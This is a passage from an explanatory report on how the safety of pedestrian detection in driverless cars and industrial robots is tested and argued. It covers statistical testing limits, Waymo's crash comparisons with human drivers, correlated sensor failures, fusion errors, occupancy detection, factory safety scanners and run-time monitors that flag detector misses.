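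A large sample may also contain too few of the situations that matter. Suppose a detector works perfectly except in one encounter in 1,000, where the scene is so unusual that the detector dangerously misses one person in 100. Its overall rate of dangerous misses is one in 100,000. In 100,000 randomly chosen encounters, testers would have a 37% chance of seeing no failure. If they tested the unusual scenes directly, 300 encounters would give them a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Targeted testing needs far fewer encounters, but somebody has to think of the scene first.

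Simulation can supply rare scenes in any quantity. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. The simulated miles support a claim about real streets only to the extent that the car would have behaved the same way there:

P(failure on the road) ≤ P(failure in simulation) + P(failure on the road after passing in simulation).

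More simulated driving reduces the first term on the right. The second depends on comparisons with reality, such as staging a scene on a track and running the same scene in the simulator. If 1,000 such pairs produce no case where the simulated car passes and the real one fails, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of three in 1,000 on the rate of such cases. Billions more simulated miles would not lower that bound. The comparison is especially hard for perception, because the simulator must reproduce what the sensors would have recorded, including glare, reflections and unusual clothing.

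*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that testing a complete system may be feasible where developers can automate the tests or have high confidence in a realistic simulation. A warehouse with a fixed layout comes closer to meeting these conditions than a city street does.

A software update replaces the version that drove the road miles. Zhao and colleagues ask how much testing the new version needs if the old one has just completed its 69 million miles. The answer depends on how confident the assessor is that the update has not made the car less safe.

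| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one needed from scratch. The assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the ambitious goal, but trusts the new one only by comparison with the old. The same calculation applies when a company moves unchanged software to a new city, except that the assessor's confidence then depends on how similar the roads are.

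Retraining a detector can improve its average performance and still make it worse for some people. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' posture tests, retraining widened one gap while narrowing most of the others. To justify 99% confidence, a developer would need to compare the old and new versions on many separate groups and conditions, not only on an overall score.

### Driverless fleets and human drivers

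A large fleet can produce useful statistics about collisions that injure people, because these are much more common than fatal ones. Nearly all the evidence comes from Waymo, because other companies publish few or no mileage figures. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. It compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, excluding freeways.

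*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison by the IIHS, which ran the night-time mannequin tests described earlier. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and includes only crashes that, based on the companies' crash narratives, a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. In the table, a ratio below 1 favours Waymo.

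| Source and type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, pedestrians | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Teoh and colleagues, cyclists | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Waymo, pedestrians injured | 7 | 93 | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.16) |
| Waymo, cyclists injured | 9 | 65 | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.26) |

Waymo's chart marks both reductions as statistically significant but gives no confidence intervals for individual crash types. The intervals shown here are calculated from Waymo's counts, treating the human benchmark as exact.

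Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers across all crash types, with an interval of 60% to 75%. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues' results are inconclusive for pedestrians and cyclists separately. The intervals include a large benefit, but also a pedestrian crash rate 69% higher than that of human drivers and a cyclist crash rate more than three times as high.

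Waymo's longer record gives much narrower intervals, but they reflect only chance variation, not errors in the human benchmark. That benchmark implies that human drivers have 0.34 crashes per million miles in which a pedestrian is injured, while Teoh and colleagues' figure for police-reported pedestrian crashes of any severity is only 0.08. Waymo raises its injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and denser areas generally have more crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities.

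At Teoh and colleagues' lower human rates, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes and 14 cyclist crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had seven pedestrian crashes, or 69% fewer, with an interval of 37% to 88%. It had nine cyclist crashes, or 34% fewer, but the interval runs from 70% fewer to 25% more. This rough comparison mixes different definitions and is probably unfair to Waymo. It ignores the denser streets where Waymo drives, and Waymo's count includes injuries that people might never have reported, while the human rates come from police records. Waymo still has a clear advantage for pedestrians, but its advantage for cyclists depends on the choice of benchmark.

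Waymo's result is also consistent with its earlier research. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found statistically significant reductions in crashes that injured pedestrians and cyclists over 56.7 million miles. The study is peer-reviewed, but it shares authors and methods with Waymo's current figures, so it does not settle whether the human benchmark is appropriate.

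The independent study has a different weakness: it relies on judgments about which crashes people would have reported. Across all companies, including supervised cars, 39 crashes involved a car touching a pedestrian, and the researchers judged 33 of them too minor to have been reported. Only one of the remaining crashes involved a driverless Waymo. Three more such Waymo crashes would have brought the company's rate almost level with the human rate.

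Those judgements depend on narratives that the companies write. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar test to the narratives. The companies' structured data named a police agency for 512 crashes, but the model labelled 240 of those crashes unreportable, nearly always because the narrative didn't mention the police.

Critics also point out that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. Jang found that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. The objection hardly applies to pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car whether or not it has passengers.

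Driving conditions matter more. In Teoh and colleagues' study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Detecting a person late is less dangerous at such speeds, and there are no mileage data by speed limit to correct for the difference. Analysts also object that the cars stay on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results may not carry over to faster roads or unfamiliar cities.

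The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones. A car that beats it improves on current traffic, which is what Waymo set out to measure, but the car may still be worse than a sober, attentive driver, and some of its remaining crashes may have been avoidable.

These figures do not include near misses. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls between robotaxis and pedestrians and cyclists. Such reports cannot be used to compare robotaxis with human drivers without data on how often human drivers have similar close calls, but they can still help to identify a weakness before it injures someone.

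Waymo's cars have now driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but this does not prove that the cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. The calculation applies only to a record without a death, and Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together. The company says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful result on deaths alone.

The total also pools many software versions. Waymo argues that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics and that most of the miles are recent. Using Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, a new version would need to drive about nine million miles without injuring a pedestrian to show that it was better than they are. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week can do this within weeks, but by then the version is already on public roads. Noticing that an update had made the car worse would take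 much longer. Waymo's cars have had one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, and a version that doubled the rate would have one every 19 million, so months could pass before the change could be distinguished from chance.

### What a good average can hide

The earlier worked example showed that a detector could meet an overall limit and still miss children far more often. This can happen because the overall failure rate is an average of the groups' failure rates, weighted by each group's share of encounters. If testers show only that the overall rate is below some limit L, the rate for a group with share s could be as high as L/s.

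The fleet results can hide poor performance for a small group in the same way. Suppose wheelchair users account for 1% of the 93 pedestrian injury crashes expected from human drivers, or about one crash. If all seven of Waymo's crashes had involved wheelchair users, its cars would be injuring them at more than seven times the human rate, even though the overall reduction would still be 93%. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the published total is not enough to rule it out.

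Children are a less hypothetical case, because detectors often missed them in street photographs. If they made up 3% of the expected crashes, the same share as in Li and colleagues' images, human drivers would have injured about 2.8 children over Waymo's mileage. The girl hit in Santa Monica is presumably one of Waymo's seven cases. If she was the only child among them, the best estimate would be that Waymo had 64% fewer crashes injuring children than human drivers would have had, but the 95% interval would run from 99% fewer to twice as many. Even if Waymo had injured no children, the evidence would not quite meet the usual standard of proof, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 6% chance of injuring none.

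Publishing the ages of the people hit would help, but evidence about small groups would still take hundreds of millions of miles to collect. Developers can get it much sooner by testing encounters with those groups directly. To show that a system dangerously misses wheelchair users in no more than one in 1,000 encounters, they need 3,000 encounters without a failure. A fleet would need about three million ordinary encounters to collect that many, while a team staging 30 a day on a closed course would finish in 100 days. The staged encounters would have to vary in the person, chair, clothing, light and direction of travel, because 3,000 runs with one dummy in one wheelchair would mostly repeat the same trial.

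## Independent sensors and stopping for any obstacle

Staged encounters cover only the people testers have thought of, so developers also try to make a car's safety depend less on one detector recognising a person. They can add a second sensor whose detector fails on different people, or make the car brake for anything solid in its path.

### How much a second channel helps

A channel is a sensor and the software that interprets its data. Suppose a car has a camera channel and a lidar channel that each miss one person in 1,000, and it brakes if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, the probability that both channels miss the same person is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

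Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as a parked van that hides the person from both sensors. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. The probability that both channels miss the person is then

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. The shared tenth makes the pair 100 times worse than the independent calculation suggests. In the last column of this table, the shared cause also defeats a third channel.

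| Share of misses with a common cause | Two channels both miss | Three channels all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If sensor channels share even 1% of their misses, a third channel adds almost no protection. The developer gains more by finding and removing the cause of the shared misses.

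Independence would also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Showing directly that the miss rate is below one in a million takes three million encounters. With independent channels, testers would need only about 3,700 encounters per channel to show that each misses fewer than one in 1,000, with 95% confidence in both results together.

The difficulty is proving independence, as Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, explain. If each channel misses a share p of people and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss the same person with a probability of about

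ρp + p².

If two sensors each miss a person with probability p = 0.001, the correlation ρ between their misses can be no higher than about 0.001 for the chance that both miss to stay near one in a million. Measuring a correlation that precisely takes about (1.645/0.001)² = 2.7 million encounters, almost as many as testing the whole car would take.

### Do cameras, lidar and radar miss the same people?

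A developer who cannot measure such a small correlation might argue from physics that it must be low. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes this argument. Radar works well in bad weather, which impairs cameras, but it can react to irrelevant metal objects, which do not affect cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but according to the paper, cameras would miss objects, while lidar would report nonexistent ones because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. If so, cameras and lidar would rarely miss the same object.

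The argument is reasonable for many conditions, but it leaves out some shared causes of failure. Fog can also weaken a laser pulse, so lidar may miss people in it too. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of stationary objects, which both radar and lidar software can have difficulty separating from the background. Other shared causes are unrelated to the scene. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) list faults that can affect cameras, lidar and radar alike, including vibration that shifts the sensors relative to one another and errors in the time stamps the car uses to align their data.

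Neural networks can also make the same mistakes because they find the same examples hard. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 when both learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate ones. Giving the networks different designs made almost no difference. As a stand-in for different sensors, the team showed networks three-dimensional digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation more, but not enough for the testing argument to work. These are toy tasks, so the figures do not apply to cars, but they show that separately trained networks need not fail independently.

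Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same nuScenes recordings of real streets and noted which detectors, if any, found each of 187,544 objects. The table compares how often both missed an object with how often both would have missed one if their misses were independent.

| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed, if independent | Both missed, measured |
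|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| All types, within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All types, 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| All types, 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |

The second sensor clearly helps, since the camera found 13.7% of all pedestrians after the lidar had missed them. But the figures for pedestrians imply a correlation of about 0.31 between the two detectors' misses. Distance explains part of this correlation, because both detectors do worse on people far away. But even within each distance band, both detectors missed the same object more often than independence predicts. Within 10 metres, where a miss is most dangerous, this happened 1.8 times as often as predicted.

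The miss rates are much higher than a car's would be. Cao and colleagues counted an object as found only if the detector placed it accurately enough, so a box 70 centimetres square placed 40 centimetres too far away counted as a miss. Their recordings also include people who are distant or mostly hidden. The correlation might differ for better detectors. If it stayed at 0.31 and each channel missed one person in 1,000, about one person in 3,200 would be missed by both.

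### When fusion discards a correct detection

A car with several channels also needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Suppose each channel misses one person in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one empty scene in 1,000, and that these errors are independent.

| The car brakes if | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels detects something | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
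| Both of two channels detect it | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| At least two of three channels detect it | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 330,000 |

The one-in-a-million figure for misses therefore applies only to a car that responds when either channel detects someone. If it responds only when both do, it misses twice as many people as a car with one channel.

*Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports crashes that this kind of rule caused in simulations of Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that combines a camera and radar. Openpilot's default rule ignored every radar detection when the camera's confidence that something was ahead was below 50%, unless the car was moving slowly and something was close. In one crash, a cyclist cut in from the right. The radar detected the cyclist at 3.9 metres, when the true distance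 was 2.9 metres, but the camera's confidence was too low. The system therefore registered nothing ahead, and the car accelerated into the cyclist.

The team searched for such cases and found more than 150 across two fusion methods. To check that fusion was the cause, they reran each crash with a rule that always chose the more accurate sensor, and counted only the crashes that the rule prevented. No real car could use that rule, because it requires knowing the true distance. Because the team deliberately looked for failures, the total does not indicate how often they would happen on the road.

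Networks that combine sensor data before detecting objects have no such written rule, but they may learn to rely on one sensor. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), researchers gave each object a 50% chance of losing all its laser points. The fusion detectors' scores fell by about half, as did those of lidar-only detectors, although the camera images still showed the objects. With all lidar data removed, the fusion detectors found nothing. A safety case that counted the camera as a backup for these detectors would therefore have been wrong.

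*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) distinguishes redundant sensors from independent ones. Sensors that feed a single model of the world may be redundant, because they cover the same area, without being independent. To claim independence, a developer would need separate channels, such as one that can drive safely with cameras alone and another that can do so with radar and lidar.

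### The dispute over camera-only cars

Most developers of driverless cars have assumed that cameras, lidar and radar need to compensate for one another's weaknesses. Tesla broke with that consensus in 2016, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019 and described the sensors as expensive and unnecessary (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025 he said that "lidar and radar reduce safety" because of "sensor contention", in which the sensors disagree and the car has to decide which one to rely on (Electrek, 2025).

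Openpilot's simulated crash shows that sensor contention is a real problem, but it does not support removing the radar. The radar was right, and without it the car would have had only the camera, which detected no one.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued the opposite in a talk covered by Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). He accepts that people drive with their eyes alone, so cameras are a reasonable choice for matching or assisting human drivers. But he argues that a driverless car must be far safer than a human, and that with weak sensing, safety improvements level off too early. In one of his examples, a camera showed almost nothing during a dust storm in Phoenix, while the lidar clearly detected a pedestrian at the roadside. In another, a branch stuck to a car and the wipers could not remove it, so the car used its other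 sensors to drive back to the depot.

Dolgov also says that Waymo's sensors are "not backups to each other". A separate network processes the data from each sensor, and the car merges the results into a single view. The merged view may well detect more people than any sensor alone, but that doesn't show that the sensors miss people independently, so a safety case for such a car could not simply multiply their miss rates.

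Crash statistics do not settle the dispute. Electrek says Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the front seat, but Tesla's and Waymo's cars differ in much more than their sensors. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Fortune that Waymo's system cannot be compared statistically with others because there are no comparable safety metrics. Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust are more direct evidence of a weakness in camera-only sensing. Extra cameras would help little in fog or darkness, because these affect all of a car's cameras at once.

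### Braking for occupied space

Uber's radar and lidar both detected Elaine Herzberg, but the software mislabelled her, so independent sensors would not have saved her. Class-agnostic detection lets a car brake for occupied space without identifying what is there. Cruise's taxi did this, but it braked too late.

The software divides the space around the car into small cubes called voxels, often about 20 centimetres wide. When a laser pulse bounces back from a point, the software marks the voxel there as occupied and those along the pulse's path as free. Voxels that no pulse has reached remain unknown. The software then removes the voxels that belong to the road surface, and the planner checks whether any remaining occupied voxels lie in the car's path. Newer methods train a neural network to predict which voxels are occupied, sometimes from camera images alone.

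A planner can brake for occupied voxels without separating them into objects. To track an object's movement, however, the software has to group that object's voxels. *UniOcc* (2025) provides tools that join neighbouring voxels if they share a face and a label. The paper cautions that the network may predict only part of an object, which makes the object's measured size unreliable.

People are difficult to detect because they are thin. *QueryOcc* (2025) notes that pedestrians and traffic cones can blur or disappear in methods that represent the scene as a grid viewed from above. *From Binary to Semantic* (2025) attributes its weaker results on bicycles, motorcycles and cones to its voxel size. *Semantic Occupancy Prediction with Dual Range-Voxel Representation* (2026) reports that, in tests of a lidar method, predicted and true occupied space overlapped by 58.4% overall but only 11.4% for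 people.

The method may protect people better than its 11.4% score suggests. The score counts a person's voxels as wrong if the network labels them as something else, even though the car would still brake for them. Small errors in position also lower the score a lot. If a person fills a column two voxels wide and two deep, and the network predicts that column one voxel to the side, the overlap is only 33%. Larger voxels reduce this penalty. In *An Instance-Centric Panoptic Occupancy Prediction Benchmark for Autonomous Driving* (2026), one method scored 15.2% with 5-centimetre voxels and 32.6% with 50-centimetre ones. A developer who chose the voxel size by this score would pick voxels too large to show the shape of a leg.

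Someone lying in the road is harder still to detect. Suppose that a lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart. At 34 metres, the distance a car needs for an automated emergency stop from 45 mph, neighbouring beams are

34 × tan 0.4° = 0.24 metres

apart. About seven beams hit a standing adult 1.7 metres tall, but only one hits a body 25 centimetres high. If the software discards returns close to the ground to avoid mistaking bumps for obstacles, it may discard that one as well. A person behind a parked car with only their head showing also returns very few points. Indoor robots face similar limits: *AdaOcc* (2026) reports that its method can under-represent thin objects and those that are only weakly visible.

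Class-agnostic detection also registers things that a car could safely drive through, such as steam from a manhole or a drifting plastic bag, because they reflect laser pulses. To avoid braking for them, developers can require an object to reach a certain size or persist for several frames, or use a classifier to identify harmless objects. Each of these filters can discard detections of a person, and the classifier makes safety depend on recognizing objects again.

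Aslam and colleagues propose a compromise for situations unlike those in the training data, a backup system that uses no machine learning. It groups neighboring lidar points and fits simple shapes to them within fixed size limits, treating cylinders as pedestrians and rectangles as vehicles. Engineers can inspect these rules, but a person pushing a bicycle fits neither shape well. The backup can also share the main system's lidar, in which case it will miss anyone the lidar does not register. Aslam and colleagues acknowledge that with redundancy, the car must still determine which output is correct when the two conflict.

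### What false braking costs

The risk that false braking causes a rear-end crash depends on how long the car brakes. Suppose a car travelling at 45 mph brakes at 7.72 m/s², and a driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. If the first car keeps braking, the second hits it while travelling about 26 mph faster. If the first car releases its brakes after one second, the second can slow to match its speed with more than 8 metres to spare. Many more false alarms are therefore acceptable if the car cancels them quickly.

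Investigations of driver assistance give some idea of the harm in practice. NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla cars, citing a low demonstrated hazard (NHTSA, 2026; Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Two investigations of Honda's automatic emergency braking involved more harm (NHTSA, 2024; NHTSA, 2025).

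| Cars | Reported incidents | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | About 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | At least 1,294 | 47 | 93 incidents with injuries |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | 8 people |

The reports do not establish that the road was empty each time, and they cannot be used to calculate a rate per mile. The Honda crashes may also be unrelated to the alleged defect. Still, the contrast suggests that the number of false alarms does not reliably indicate how much harm they cause, perhaps because some cars brake harder or for longer than others. The Tesla investigation covered the 2021 and 2022 models, and Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, so the total does not show whether removing radar made false braking more or less common.

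A car can slow gently as soon as something might be in its path, then brake hard if the next few frames confirm it. Uber's software did neither during its one-second suppression period.

### Protective fields in factories and warehouses

Mobile robots in factories normally stop for any obstacle. A typical robot has a safety-rated laser scanner near the floor that sweeps a beam across a flat area in front. If anything enters the part of that area called the protective field, the scanner triggers a stop without a neural network first deciding whether the object is a person.

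The field must cover the robot's stopping distance, which follows the same formula as a car's, plus an allowance z for measurement error:

L = vt + v²/2a + z,

where t is now the response time of the scanner and controls. A robot that travels at 1.5 m/s, responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², with an allowance of 0.2 metres, needs

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5²/2 + 0.2 = 1.8 metres.

This assumes that the person stands still. ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards around machines, assumes that people walk towards a hazard at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 1.8 seconds to stop, so allowing for someone who keeps walking straight at it adds 2.9 metres. Many robots switch to a longer field when they speed up and a shorter one when they slow down.

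Several standards support this design. IEC 61496-3 covers the scanner. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, specifies detection tests with two cylinders. One is 70 millimetres wide and 400 millimetres tall, about the size of a lower leg. The other is 200 millimetres wide and 600 millimetres long, and lies on the floor. ISO 3691-4 also requires the detection function to reach performance level d, the second highest of five levels in ISO 13849-1. At this level, dangerous failures must average fewer than one per million hours.

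The level d limit is the same number as the limit in the earlier worked example, which allowed 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour with pedestrians whom the detector misses. But level d limits equipment failures that would stop the scanner from working. It does not count people whom a working scanner cannot register, such as someone leaning over the beam with their feet outside the field. Factories can use such a limit because, unlike the developers of a camera network, they have a simple written specification for what the sensor must detect, and testers can use a cylinder to check that the sensor meets it.

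The standards also cannot prevent every accident. In December 2015, the raised forks of a driverless forklift came down on a 45-year-old worker at a water-bottling plant and killed him. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) reports that strips of plastic torn from pallet wrapping often obstructed the sensors of the plant's forklifts. A scanner that scans the floor ahead does not protect someone beneath a raised load, and a worker may come close to the machine to clear each false stop.

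A car at 45 mph could not use the same method. It needs 34 metres to stop, but the protective fields of commercial safety scanners usually reach less than 10 metres. Even with a longer-range scanner, the field would have to be too wide. The car takes 3 seconds to stop, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4.8 metres in that time, so protecting someone about to step into its path would require a field extending almost 5 metres on each side. On an ordinary street, that area includes the pavement and the oncoming lane, so the car would hardly ever move.

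A narrow field is enough for a slow robot because people usually have time to step out of its way. A car at 45 mph has about 180 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as the robot at 1.5 m/s. Stopping is also usually safe for a robot in a warehouse aisle, but a car that stops suddenly in fast traffic creates a new danger. A car therefore has to predict where people will go, which again requires it to distinguish a pedestrian from a signpost.

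### The 2023 robot death in South Korea

In November 2023, an industrial robot that lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets killed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. The robot's arm pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

The first reports described a recognition failure. The Korea Times (2023) carried a Yonhap news agency report, citing police, that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box.

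Police soon gave a different account. Kim, in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, reported for the Associated Press that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a problem with the machine. The head of investigations at the local police station said the machine simply moved boxes and was not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence. Another official, speaking anonymously, said it was "clearly not" a case of the robot confusing a human with a box. The robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes, and security video indicated that the man had approached holding a box, which probably triggered the arm.

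These were preliminary findings, and police were still checking for technical defects and safety problems. If the later account is right, the sensors correctly detected a box, and a more accurate box detector would have made no difference. A protective field that stopped the arm when anyone came within reach could have saved him, if it stayed on during the inspection. Cutting the power before he approached could also have saved him, though an inspector may need the machine running to see what is wrong with it.

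## Monitors and mathematical guarantees

Testers can check a warehouse scanner with a cylinder, but no simple object can represent everyone a car might meet. Some safety arguments therefore accept that the detector will miss people, and depend on either detecting those misses when they happen or showing that errors will stay within a stated limit. Run-time monitors are meant to detect the misses, while conformal prediction and perception contracts are meant to show that errors will stay within the limit.

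### What a monitor can pick up

A run-time monitor is software that checks the detector's output while the car is driving and raises an alarm when that output looks unreliable. It can't compare the output with people's true positions, so it has to rely on indirect signs.

Disagreement between sensors can be a sign of a perception error. Aslam and colleagues fitted a Volkswagen with a monitor that compares the objects found by a camera network and a lidar network. It checks only a zone around the car that grows with speed and braking distance, because disagreements about distant objects would set it off constantly. In a car park, the team placed a box with a poster of a car on it in the road. The camera network labelled the box a truck, the lidar network did not label it as a vehicle, and the monitor triggered an emergency stop.

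A monitor can also compare the outputs of several networks on the same image. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) use the spread of the networks' scores for a stop sign as a rough measure of uncertainty. They set any score below 0.2 to zero. If every network misses the sign, the scores and their spread are all zero, which looks like perfect agreement. The average score would also be low, but a low average indicates a miss only if the car already has information that a sign should be there.

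Another sign of a possible detector failure is a track that ends without a reason. If the tracker predicts a pedestrian at a spot in plain view and the detector finds nobody there, either the person has moved unexpectedly or the detector has failed. Cruise's software dropped a woman it had tracked for more than half a minute. A monitor that checks for lost tracks could have treated her disappearance as an emergency, but it cannot help someone the car has never detected.

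A monitor can also look for inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection) by measuring how far an image, or the network's internal response to it, lies from the training examples. In another of Aslam and colleagues' tests, a person lay in the car's path, a posture that was not in the training data. The monitor flagged the scene and the car stopped. After the team retrained the network on the recording, the network recognised the person and the alarm no longer sounded. These demonstrations show that the monitors can work, but the team did not measure how often they do.

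Out-of-distribution monitors did less well in larger tests, because detectors also miss many people in ordinary images. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) used monitors to reject photographs in which a detector had probably missed someone. The detector found 64.3% of the people in the full set of photographs, and 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the photographs that three standard out-of-distribution monitors accepted, so the monitors had removed hardly any of the misses. In a factory study, *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), an out-of-distribution filter likewise removed only two of 436 failures to predict a person's movement.

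The last sign is the network's own uncertainty. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested whether a detector was more likely to have missed something in a lidar frame when its highest confidence score for that frame was low. They used AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher alarm score to a random frame with a miss than to a random frame without one. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. This method scored 0.44, worse than guessing, probably because misses are more common in crowded frames, which also tend to contain a few very confident detections. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a classifier on a camera detector's confidence scores and got an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85.

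A confident miss, in which the network's output shows no sign of a person, can defeat all of these checks. The network produces no box, so there is no low score to flag. If the other sensors miss the same person, their output agrees with the detector's. If the car never detected the person earlier, there is no track whose loss could raise an alarm. The street may also look ordinary, so a check for unusual scenes may not flag it.

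*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes software that uses a car's planner to choose which parts of an image to examine at high resolution. It adds hypothetical objects to the scene and selects the places where one would change what the car does. On three driving datasets, this led to the same action as examining the whole image at high resolution in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, while using about a quarter of the pixels. The high-resolution detector can still miss someone in the places it examines.

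### Measured detection rates

The most successful recent monitors read the detector's internal activations, which are the numbers its layers compute. Researchers train these monitors on frames where they know whether the detector missed something. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor tracks the activations over four frames. Keser and Knoll's monitor learns which layers to rely on. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor compares the activations with those of a large general-purpose vision network.

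| Monitor | What it checks | AUROC | Result at one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues | A lidar detector on city streets | 0.70 | Flags 95% of frames with a miss and 76% of frames without one |
| Keser and Knoll | Two camera detectors, each on two driving datasets | 0.72 to 0.91 | Fails to flag 3% to 21% of frames with a miss |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | A camera detector finding people in everyday photographs | 0.93 | Flags about 5% of images without a miss; the detector finds 84.5% of people in the images it accepts |

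The rows are not directly comparable, because the detectors, images and definitions of a miss differ. Yatbaz and colleagues, for example, counted any road user missed within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

Yatbaz and colleagues' test set had 6,019 frames, and the detector missed something in 918 of them. At the setting in the table, the monitor would flag about 870 of those frames and 3,870 of the others. A flag therefore raises the probability of a miss only from 15% to 18%. The absence of a flag is more informative because it lowers the probability to about 4%, but only a fifth of frames go unflagged. To catch 99% of the frames with a miss, the monitor would have to flag more than 90% of the frames without one. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using it as one signal among several, not as a standalone alarm.

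Keser and Knoll's lowest figure, 3%, also comes at a price. It belongs to the detector and dataset with the lowest AUROC, 0.72. For a monitor with an AUROC of A that catches a share t of the frames with a miss, the false-alarm rate is normally at least

1 + t − 2A = 1 + 0.97 − 2 × 0.72 = 0.53,

so it would flag more than half of the frames in which the detector missed nothing.

Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor is the strongest of the three, and the only one trained specifically on missed people. The detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. On images with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor must also run a second large network on every image it checks, and the team has not yet measured the delay this causes.

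### From warning to stop

When the monitor raises an alarm, the car can slow down, leave more room, switch to a backup detector, stop, or prompt a human to take over. If the monitor needs half a second of frames to raise an alarm, and the car then makes the automated emergency stop described earlier, a car travelling at 25 mph stops 2.3 seconds and 18 metres after the first suspicious frame. At 45 mph, stopping takes 3.5 seconds and 44 metres.

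Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time needs 25.8 metres to stop on dry asphalt and about twice as far, 50.7 metres, on wet. Handing over to a human takes even longer, as Tesla's late visibility alerts showed.

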